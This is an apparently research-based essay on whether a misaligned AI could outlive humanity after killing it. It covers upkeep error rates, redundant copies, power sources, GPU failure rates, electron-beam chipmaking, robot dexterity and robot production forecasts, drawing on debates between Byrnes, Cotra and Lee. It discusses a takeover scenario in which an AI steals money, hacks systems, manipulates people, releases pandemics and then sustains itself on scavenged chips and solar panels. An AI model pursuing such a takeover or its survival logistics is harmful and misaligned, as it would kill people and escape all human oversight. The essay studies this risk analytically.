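Longer jobs offer more chances to make a mistake. METR measures how well models handle longer tasks with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR put the horizon at at least 16 hours for a 50% success rate, but 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80%. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50% figure could be higher.

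Some parts of upkeep need a much better success rate than 80%. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on 186-minute tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes (186 × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.8). This is a rough extrapolation, since METR's tasks are not upkeep and real failures are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but it shows that a model with a long 50% time horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

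As with the 1,000 critical repairs in the earlier example, small error rates add up unless the agent catches its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37% if it catches no errors, 61% if it catches and repairs half of them, and 90% if it catches and repairs nine in ten. Catching mistakes is therefore the skill that would help agents most, and those that declare success too early are weak at it.

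Most uncorrected errors would leave the AI slow or unavailable for a while, and it could try again if another copy was still running. The worst errors, such as deleting the model along with its backups, would prevent another attempt.

Extra copies protect well against such errors if they fail independently, even if no single copy is very reliable. If ten copies each have a 50% chance of lasting a month, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.5¹⁰). If the survivors restored the others every month, the group would have about a 99% chance of lasting a year.

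But copies of one model may fail together. Suppose each copy still has a 50% chance of lasting the month, but there is a one in five chance each month of a shared fault, such as a bad software update, that stops all ten. The chance that at least one copy survives the month falls to 80%, and the chance that the group lasts a year falls to about 7% (0.8¹²). Ninety more copies would barely change these figures.

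It is unclear how often copies would fail together. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent often succeeds at a task in one attempt and fails in another, so a second copy could sometimes repair what the first could not. But in SREGym, agents faced with a faulty disk blamed the application in every run, so more copies would only have repeated the mistake. A mixture of models might do better, because Fu and colleagues found that models fail in different ways. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, whereas several others more often changed settings they should have left alone. But a misaligned AI that relied on other models for its upkeep would have to make sure that they shared its goals or did not realise what they were maintaining.

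## How long chips and power would last without people, and what could be rebuilt

An AI that could repair all its own software would still stop when its electricity failed or its last chips broke. If everyone died, it would have to learn to replace its equipment before that equipment wore out.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) says he thinks AI systems could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then build up their own industry. He is replying to AI Impacts' murder-suicide argument, though he says his fear of AI does not depend much on this reply. Even if he is wrong, people might spend decades building chips and robots for an AI that later killed them.

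His view depends on an unusual forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become AGI. He expects a different kind of AI that would learn more like a brain and match a person while running on roughly one gaming GPU. If he is right, existing chips might run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

A commenter on the post thought that many fears about AI rest on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence could do without long supply chains. Tiny self-copying machines might make this possible, but the commenter expected that developing them would take at least a year of physical experiments, and that the AI would depend on people until they worked. Each failed experiment uses up time and materials, whereas a game-playing program can lose millions of games while using very little of either.

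Byrnes answered that an AI would not need such machines. In his view, within days or weeks it could earn or steal a fortune, hack nearly every computer system and get people to do what it wanted, including releasing new pandemics. If the electric grid then failed, the AI could rebuild from a single chip with a solar panel and a remotely operated robot. He thought it would realistically have many such setups around the world.

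The commenter replied that chips, panels and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. An AI that had not automated the economy first would have little computing power and few easily mined resources. It might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

Byrnes then imagined that everyone on Earth drops dead at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. He wrote that solar cells can work for 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades. The AI would also keep its chips cool and free of dust because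 it could not yet replace them. He granted that it would need a long time to run a chip industry, but thought it would have as much time as it needed.

The commenter answered that grids would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months, so the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. As evidence, the commenter cited two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. Home solar panels where he lives shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wires, and that the AI could too.

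The commenter had not realised that the AI was off the grid. Once that was clear, the commenter agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly, and that a misaligned AGI was therefore an existential threat. But the commenter had also argued that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people are no longer needed, not killing them. In the commenter's view, that automation takes time that people could use. The commenter's comparison was Stalin, who took power patiently within a state whose logistics other people handled and never had to build a civilisation from nothing.

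The commenter's concession applies only to an AI that already has its own power, a chip that can run it and robots good enough to scavenge. An AI might lack one of these when it attacked. The thought experiment also assumes that no one survives, but RAND's study expects a pandemic to spare some isolated communities, and a few hostile survivors could easily smash a solar panel.

### How long the power would last

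The commenter was probably right about the grid. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Automatic controls handle small disturbances, but people restart power plants that have shut down and keep coal moving from the stockpile to the boiler. Some individual power sources would last longer than the grid. The times below are rough estimates, because nobody has tested this by abandoning a large working grid.

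| Source | What would probably stop it | Time without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | Fuel no longer reaches the boiler | Hours to a few days |
| Gas plant | An automatic shutdown, or falling pressure in the pipeline | Hours to weeks |
| Nuclear plant | An automatic shutdown after a fault or the loss of the grid | Hours to weeks |
| Hydroelectric plant | A mechanical fault, or debris blocking the water intake | Days to months |
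| Diesel backup generator | An empty fuel tank | One to a few days |
| Solar panels with batteries | Worn-out batteries and electronics | Around ten years |

The Straight Dope estimated that most hydroelectric plants would keep running for days or weeks without people. Participants in other online debates about AI survival suggest weeks or months for both hydroelectric and nuclear plants. That seems optimistic for nuclear plants because most reactors shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid, even though they can run for 18 months or more between refuellings.

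An AI that controlled a power plant's computers might keep its power on for longer than these figures suggest, because it would not have to save the whole grid. It could disconnect one dam from the failing grid and use the dam to power one data centre. It would still need robots to clear debris and replace worn parts.

Solar panels would last longest. They typically lose about half a percent of their output each year, so after 30 years they would still produce about 86% of their original output (0.995³⁰). Batteries and the electronics that convert the panels' output wear out sooner, but the AI could scavenge replacements from other buildings. It could also do without batteries by switching itself off every night.

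The number of panels depends on the size of the AI. A gaming computer might draw 500 watts. A 400-watt panel in a sunny place averages about 80 watts over day and night, so the computer would need six or seven panels. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts and would need about 125 panels, which would fit on a supermarket roof. A cluster of 16,384 such chips would need about 256,000 panels, not counting those needed to power its cooling.

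Byrnes's example therefore works if a human-level AI fits on one gaming GPU. If it needed a few servers, solar panels on a large roof could still power it. An AI that needed a whole data centre would have to keep a power plant running or take over a large solar farm, and the commenter's two-week deadline would be much closer to the truth.

### How fast an unrepaired data centre would shrink

Chips would last longer than the grid, but it is unclear how long. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, while Byrnes mentions decades. The difference may be partly due to how heavily the chips are used. Data centres run their chips hot almost all day, and owners often replace them before they wear out because newer ones are cheaper to run. An AI that couldn't buy more could make its chips last longer by running them slowly and keeping them cool.

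Records from large data centres give some evidence about chips in heavy use. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours (54 × 24 ÷ 419). Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the other interruptions.

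Interruptions are so frequent partly because the chips in a training run work together, so one failure can halt the whole job. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that even if each link between a chip and a network switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably hit its first link failure in under half an hour. With one link per GPU, the expected wait is 43,800 hours ÷ 100,000, or about 26 minutes. After training, an AI could run as many separate copies, and a broken link would stop only the copies that used it.

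Counting interruptions can also overstate how many chips have died, because software may only have to restart the job, and one faulty machine can cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so counting each interruption as a lost server would have overstated the loss about fivefold.

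These records can still give a range for how fast a cluster would shrink without repairs. In a pessimistic case, each of Meta's hardware interruptions would have permanently removed a server with eight GPUs. About 327 of the 2,048 servers would have failed in 54 days, and if each remaining server were as likely to fail in the next 54 days, half the cluster would be gone in eight months. In an optimistic case, only the 58.7% of interruptions that Meta traced to GPUs would have caused permanent losses, and each would have destroyed one GPU. The cluster would then have lost 246 of its 16,384 GPUs in 54 days and would take almost seven years to shrink by half.

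The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and again 78% came from hardware. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and the vendor had to repair many of those failures.

| Assumption | Half the hardware gone after | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: every hardware interruption destroys a server | 8 months | 0.5% |
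| 32,000-GPU job: every hardware interruption destroys a server | 13 months | 4% |
| IBM: 5% fails each month | 14 months | 5% |
| IBM: 2% fails each month | 34 months | 30% |
| Llama 3: every GPU interruption destroys one GPU | 6.8 years | 60% |

IBM's figures are probably the best guide, because they count hardware failures rather than interruptions. They are likely to be too pessimistic for an AI with capable robots, which could build working servers from the good parts of broken ones. They would be too optimistic if the cooling failed or once aging machines began to fail faster, because all the figures in the table assume a constant failure rate.

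Failure rates also vary widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. The failure rate per GPU would have been about six times that of the Llama 3 run. Engineers can lower the rate. In the 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation fell from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4%, after engineers fixed particular faults and quickly isolated bad chips. Memory faults became the largest cause, at 22.9%.

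It is unclear which parts of a GPU would fail first. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system, and found that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the H100 has memory errors about three times as often as Nvidia's older A100. An AI choosing which chips to keep might do better with an older model.

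Data centres keep spare machines to cover failures. Cui projected that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failed GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open language model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. The developers had hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had disabled a server and nobody had repaired it, the spares would have lasted about a month.

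Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which would be harder for an AI to deal with than a dead server. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause of such faults. An AI running on a faulty chip might make reasoning mistakes while looking for the fault. It could compare the results of several copies of itself on different machines, but this would use more chips.

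### Making a stock of chips last

A shrinking cluster could still run an AI for a long time if the AI needed only a small part of it. At IBM's failure rates, going from 2,048 servers to one, which takes 11 halvings, would take about 12 to 31 years. If the AI ran all its servers, starting with twice as many would add only one more halving, or one to three years.

The chips would last much longer if the AI stored most of them. Suppose it ran 1,024 of the 16,384 chips and kept the others switched off in a clean, dry place. At a failure rate of 2–5% a month, it would use up 20 to 51 chips a month, and its 15,360 spares would last between 25 and 62 years. This assumes that chips do not decay in storage. Some people in these debates think unused chips would last for many decades, and they point to millions of new ones in warehouses and in transit. A storage life that long is plausible, but AI chips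 of this kind have not existed long enough for anyone to check. The power supplies and other parts around them would also age.

The AI might also be able to improve its software so that it needed fewer chips. If half its chips failed every 14 to 34 months, it would have to double its efficiency in the same time to keep the same number of copies running. It probably could not do this forever, but five doublings would let it do the same work with one thirty-second of the hardware.

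The commenter's claim that chips would stop working within weeks or months therefore looks wrong, if the chips have power and cooling. But Byrnes's claim that the AI would have all the time in the world goes too far. Its stock of chips might last for decades, but it would have to start making new ones before the stock ran out.

### Could a chip industry be much simpler?

Byrnes argues that the AI would not have to copy today's chip industry, which companies have designed for low cost rather than simplicity. His example is lithography, the step that draws circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints a whole section of the pattern at once but requires extremely complicated machines. Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern one spot at a time with a narrow beam of electrons. According to Byrnes, it can draw finer details, and the machines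 are vastly easier to build. They are also very slow, so he imagines an AI filling warehouses on the scale of a square kilometre with millions of them.

A rough calculation shows how slow they are. The writing time is the electric charge that the pattern needs divided by the current in the beam:

time = (dose × exposed area) ÷ current

A wafer 300 millimetres across covers about 707 square centimetres. Suppose the beam must expose half of that area at a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and carries a current of 10 nanoamperes. These are plausible values for a single beam. One layer then needs 0.035 coulombs of charge, which the beam takes 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days, to deliver. An EUV machine can process about 160 wafers an hour. Matching that rate would take nearly 160,000 beams, so each million of Byrnes's machines would replace about six EUV machines.

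But an AI alone on Earth would not have to supply a world market. If each wafer needs 20 finely drawn layers and yields 30 working chips, a thousand electron beams could draw about 445 wafers a year, enough for about 13,000 chips. A cluster of 16,384 chips that lost 2–5% of them a month would need about 4,000 to 10,000 replacements a year. Companies have good reason to avoid electron beams because they are slow, but that slowness would not stop an AI from keeping a modest number of copies running.

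Lithography is only one step. The factory would also have to purify silicon, grow it into crystals, add and etch away dozens of thin layers, make memory chips and connect the chips in a finished package. These steps need ultra-pure water, unusual chemicals and vacuum equipment, each with its own suppliers. The electron-beam machines need precise electronics, so the AI would need working chips to make its first new ones. It would also have to recover the know-how that the engineers who died had never written down.

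The AI could simplify some of these steps by making older, coarser kinds of chip, but those do far less computing for the same electricity. Byrnes suggests it could also grow brain-like computing devices in vats from plants and other common materials. Brains show that such devices are physically possible, but nobody knows how to build one.

No one in the exchange estimated how long it would take to build a minimal chip industry. Lee guessed that restarting the existing one without its employees would take decades. An AI that took 30 years might finish before a carefully stored stock of chips ran out. If it took 300 years, the commenter's minimum, it would probably fail unless stored chips could last for centuries. An AI that thinks faster than people should need less time than they would, but it could not speed up every experiment, and it would start with far less physical labor.

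### The smallest site an AI could restart from

Some people argue that an AI would need only one working site, because it could take equipment from the rest of the world. In one online debate, a participant who considered upkeep a serious constraint said the minimum was a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills. They thought such a site would be fairly easy to arrange once AI was a normal part of the economy, but very hard while robots were scarce. They doubted that even an AI controlling 10,000 existing robots could easily survive more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

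An opponent replied that the AI would inherit every warehouse, workshop, vehicle and solar panel on the planet, rather than having to start from nothing. It could also store energy or build its own power supply beforehand. Some companies already put data centres beside nuclear plants, and an AI in such a data centre would have little need for the rest of the grid.

An AI would not have to start with a complete industry. It could run on leftover equipment for years, and only one of its sites would have to survive and grow. If it had 100 sites, each with an independent 3% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But the sites could all fail for the same reason, such as having no robots able to replace a cooling pump.

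This problem is most serious for Byrnes's two robots. In another discussion, he agreed that a single robot would not achieve much. A sceptic there suspected that a robot built from car parts would be less precise and less reliable than the robot that built it, and that the work would wear out the original. A robot population can grow only if each robot builds more than one replacement before it breaks. Suppose the first robots could each build two, and each later generation built 20% fewer per robot than the one before. Successive generations would build 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82 robots each, so the fifth would not fully replace itself and the population would start to shrink. The AI would have to find machine tools and learn to make precise parts before then.

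Byrnes answers such doubts by pointing to robots that students have built for about $20,000. Under remote control, they can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. This suggests that crude hands can do a lot when a capable mind controls them. But cooking a meal is much easier than rewinding a generator or aligning an electron beam, and people can repair a kitchen robot when it breaks.

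## How soon machines could do the physical work

To outlive people, an AI would need machines that could do much harder work than cooking a meal. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such machines will exist.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

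Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work at the same time as software work, and that AI will become much more intelligent. Lee bases his largely on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He sees the same pattern at Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will take years to replace most taxis. He expects that after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and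 easy to repair.

### Poor brains or poor bodies

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their control software is poor. If she is right, better AI would make the existing robots useful almost at once, and only their number would limit what they could do. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

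One way to tell the two problems apart is to have a person control the robot. If the robot does the job well, its body is good enough for that job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. A reader of Inference Magazine adds that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a superintelligence should do at least as well.

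This evidence supports Cotra's view for the jobs that people have done remotely. It is weaker evidence about other jobs, because people chose tasks that suited the machines, and other people stood by to set up and repair the machines.

Better control software also needs training data. Language models learned from an enormous supply of text, and robots have nothing similar. Google tried to collect data with an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but closed it, according to Inference Magazine. Companies now train robots on recordings of people doing tasks or controlling robots remotely. Binder notes that robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripts or are controlled by people, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

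### How much touch a robot needs

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that robots cannot learn human dexterity by watching videos. Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

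Brooks thinks that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train humanoids on video, are collecting the wrong data. In his account, AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings, and engineers already knew how to store sound and pictures in a form that kept what people need, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also says that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

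One reader replied that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and her dexterity is far below what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader suggested a slow robot could still be useful because it can work day and night. Brooks said current methods would not teach robots to do these tasks at all, even slowly.

Robots have since learned some of them. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes in support, had proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid Robot Olympics* includes peeling an orange, which Holson thought would need forceful, precise fingertip movements. He expected home robots to be 15 years away, but robots passed much of the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's robots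 took on tasks such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. Holson had chosen some of the tasks because he thought they needed a sense of force or many-fingered hands. The company's robots used only cameras and pincer grippers, and Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting that he was wrong.

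That is strong evidence against the claim that such tasks require touch, but weaker evidence that robots could run a power station. The company gave its model extra training for the tasks, and a successful demonstration does not show how often a robot would fail in a week of unsupervised work. A repair robot would also have to reach into places where its cameras could not see.

An AI would not need hands as good as a person's, however, if it could change the work. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robots could also have tools fixed to their arms. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Brooks mainly disputes the claim that humanoids will fit into human jobs without any changes, and an AI could succeed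 even if he is right about that. But it would have to make the changes before it lost its human workers, or have robots good enough to make them afterwards.

Robot hands are also improving. Inference Magazine mentions one with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. By October 2026, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot had introduced a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface and had made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). These are a company's claims about its own products, and they give little information about how long the hands last.

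Brooks also objects that a full-sized walking robot can seriously injure someone if it falls, and he advises people to stay at least three metres away. This danger will slow sales to hospitals and homes, but it matters less here because an AI could ignore it if its robots worked in empty buildings. Those robots could also use wheels, as Brooks expects many future humanoids to do.

### Robots that break down

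Lee's objection about durability is harder to answer with a demonstration. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in its elbow fails every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, no business will want it.

How long a robot lasts also affects whether it is worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. However capable its software was, a robot that broke beyond repair after one week would have done only 168 hours of work, worth $5,040, and its owner would lose almost $25,000.

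AgiBot, which makes humanoid robots, calls building a working prototype and arranging long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AI could help engineers design tougher parts, but someone would still have to test them. For example, Inference Magazine says that simulating a new touch-sensitive material on a computer is a poor substitute for seeing how it holds up after a month of intense use.

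Durability would matter less once machines did all the work. Binder estimates that robots and computer chips would make up so little of a fully automated economy that a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow its growth. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much per year of work, so such an economy could afford fragile robots. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would even be preferable. Poor durability is therefore most serious at the start, while robots have to compete with more reliable human workers.

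### The last one per cent of a job

Even durable robots might leave people with the last 1% of many jobs. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that are simpler than humanoids, such as an arm bolted to the floor, and to pay someone to bring the parts and fix the arm when it breaks. Each company saves most of its labour costs this way and has little reason to automate the rest.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do what specialised ones cannot. She compares physical work to mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately. Later, language models became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, because companies trained them on a very wide range of text. If robots develop the same way, nobody will have to design a machine for each remaining task.

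Binder thinks it would matter little if machines still couldn't do a few tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could all move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If people had to do only one task in 100, production could grow a hundredfold.

This is a good answer to doubts about rapid economic growth, but it does not help an AI that has lost its workers. A factory that needs people for 1% of its tasks may be very productive while they are there and still stop within days if they die. An economy full of robots could therefore grow rapidly long before it could run without people.

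### Who would automate a chip factory

Chip factories are a difficult case because they depend on workers' tacit knowledge. Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each understand particular machines, including which settings prevent a particular fault, and he worries that this knowledge would disappear with them. Cotra replies that companies might train AI on these jobs while the experts were still around, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI might also work out what it needed from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

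The training route seems more dependable because it does not require the AI to rediscover anything, but it works only if factory owners want to automate these jobs. Collier, the interviewer, suggested that the owners have much stronger reasons to automate than a lunch-delivery company has to build more robots. Lee was not sure. Automation would save the salaries of a few thousand workers, but he doubted it would make the machines run much faster.

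Cotra replied that the real benefit would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can readily supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to build factories elsewhere. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable, but thought the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might limit how many get built. The potential profit gives companies a reason to teach AI this knowledge, though they may not succeed.

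Lee suspects that machines already do most routine tasks in chip factories, and that people are there mainly to repair them. If so, the remaining work is the kind of upkeep an AI would find hardest to take over. Neither Lee nor Cotra had figures for how automated TSMC or power plants are.

Collier pointed out that suppliers further up the chain may have less reason to automate. A small company that makes one pump valve, for example, may see no profit in replacing its staff. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make replacing them cheap. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI companies could buy or replace suppliers that move too slowly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready, though she calls this an open research problem. Lee's experience with Starship and Waymo suggests a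 longer delay, but neither company's customers had as much money at stake as a chip buyer does.

### Making enough robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. One is 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 and expected over 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies have claimed higher figures for Chinese makers alone, one of over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) and another of over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot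 shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

These figures show rapid growth, but some companies have fallen far behind their plans. Tesla intended to make at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. If Chinese makers had more than 97% of the 19,100 shipments that WAM cites, all other companies together shipped fewer than 600 in six months. Robots that Tesla kept for its own factories might not appear in that count.

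Most of the recent growth in humanoid robot shipments came from robots that serve or guide visitors. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter, with theme parks, shops and reception desks among the main uses. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were mostly still testing humanoids, and ITHome does not list data-centre repair among the uses. Tao and Zhang show a robot demonstrating how to inspect a power facility at a Beijing conference in August, but inspecting equipment is much easier than repairing it.

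Some simple arithmetic shows how long it might take to build enough robots. Suppose that companies make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they will have made

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

robots, which is 10.2 million after 10 years and 164 million after 14. The table shows when the number in working order would pass two thresholds under different assumptions. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion robots.

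| Output doubles every | Each robot works for | 10 million working | 100 million working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Ever | Year 10 | Year 14 |
| Year | One year | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| Year | One week | Year 17 | Year 20 |
| Six months | Ever | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Six months | One week | Year 9 | Year 11 |

While robot output keeps doubling, breakdowns only briefly delay growth in the number of working robots, but replacing the broken ones is enormously expensive. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted one week, factories would have to produce about 5.2 billion robots in year 20 to keep 100 million working. Output would probably stop doubling long before then, because nobody would pay for so many replacements.

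The world is already past the starting point in the table. If companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, their total output will pass 100 million during 2036, around the end of Cotra's ten years. According to WAM, the research firm behind the lower 2026 count expects about 60,000 humanoids this year and half a million in 2030, which means output would double about every 16 months. At that pace, the total would pass 100 million in 2039. Both dates fall within the 20 years in which Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance. His forecast therefore depends on growth slowing down or on the robots not being capable or durable enough to do the work.

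Growth might well slow down. Denain and Rivière call the six-month doubling time anomalous, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts they found are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of that kind a year, enough for 500,000 robots. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, so the better hands Lee wants could make it harder to build as many robots as he thinks necessary.

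New factories also take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating nearly unlimited demand for them. By the end of 2030, they think, output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable, 5–10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. If output then doubled every year and few robots broke down, the total would reach 100 million about six to nine years after the breakthrough, somewhat faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years. The six-to-nine-year estimate also assumes that people run the factories without help from superintelligent AI or the new robots.

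### An industry that builds its own workers

Some researchers expect much faster growth once robots can build more robots. *The industrial explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, estimates how long a population of capable robots would take to double. It starts with a US manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under very skilled AI direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to build, its work would cover that cost in five months.

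Today's robot makers spread the cost of a factory over many years of production, but doubling the number of robots every few months would require constantly building new factories, and building in a hurry costs more. Including this cost raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Savings on human managers and engineers bring it back down to about a year. The final estimate is that the first doublings would probably take a few years rather than months or decades, and that later ones would be faster as manufacturing experience grew.

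Binder reaches a similar result by a different method. He used US government data from 2017 on what each of 402 industries bought from the others and what equipment it owned. From this he calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced every worker and companies put everything they made into more production. Suppose, for illustration, that machines and buildings worth $100 could produce another $100 worth each year, after replacing whatever had worn out. The stock would double every year. If people consumed half of the new output, the stock would grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months.

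Both of these are Binder's results for the US economy, and even with construction delays, the doubling time would be well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and extra machines would have no one to operate them. The change would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Mining would slow growth only slightly because it makes up about 1% of output.

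These estimates do not settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee, because they rest on assumptions that Lee doubts. *The industrial explosion* assumes robots that can do every physical task as well as a person. Binder assumes an AI that can do all remote work, and argues that it could therefore operate robots and that hardware is not the bottleneck. If these assumptions are correct, the estimates weaken Lee's claim that decades would pass between a good prototype and a world full of robots, but they do not show when anyone will build the prototype.

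Some critics of *The industrial explosion* think its forecasts are too fast, and others think they are too slow. One critic in the second group thinks the post underrates superintelligence. The post used the doubling time of fruit flies, a few days at most, as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply, but this critic saw no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. One author agreed that it was not an upper bound but noted that fruit flies cannot build an economy. Machines that copy themselves quickly help keep an AI running only if they can also make everything else it needs.

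Another critic proposed that AI would skip conventional robots and design insects that multiply like fruit flies and then merge into large biological robots. If a population of 1,000 insects weighing one milligram each doubled every two days, it would weigh as much as 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days. The arithmetic is right, but another commenter called the idea "a bit silly" for any near-term AI, since it would require a superintelligent understanding of biology. The authors knew of no case in which metamorphosis combines millions of small animals into one large one, and pointed out that larger organisms generally reproduce more slowly. They still thought there was some chance that AI would go straight to tiny machines or advanced biotechnology.

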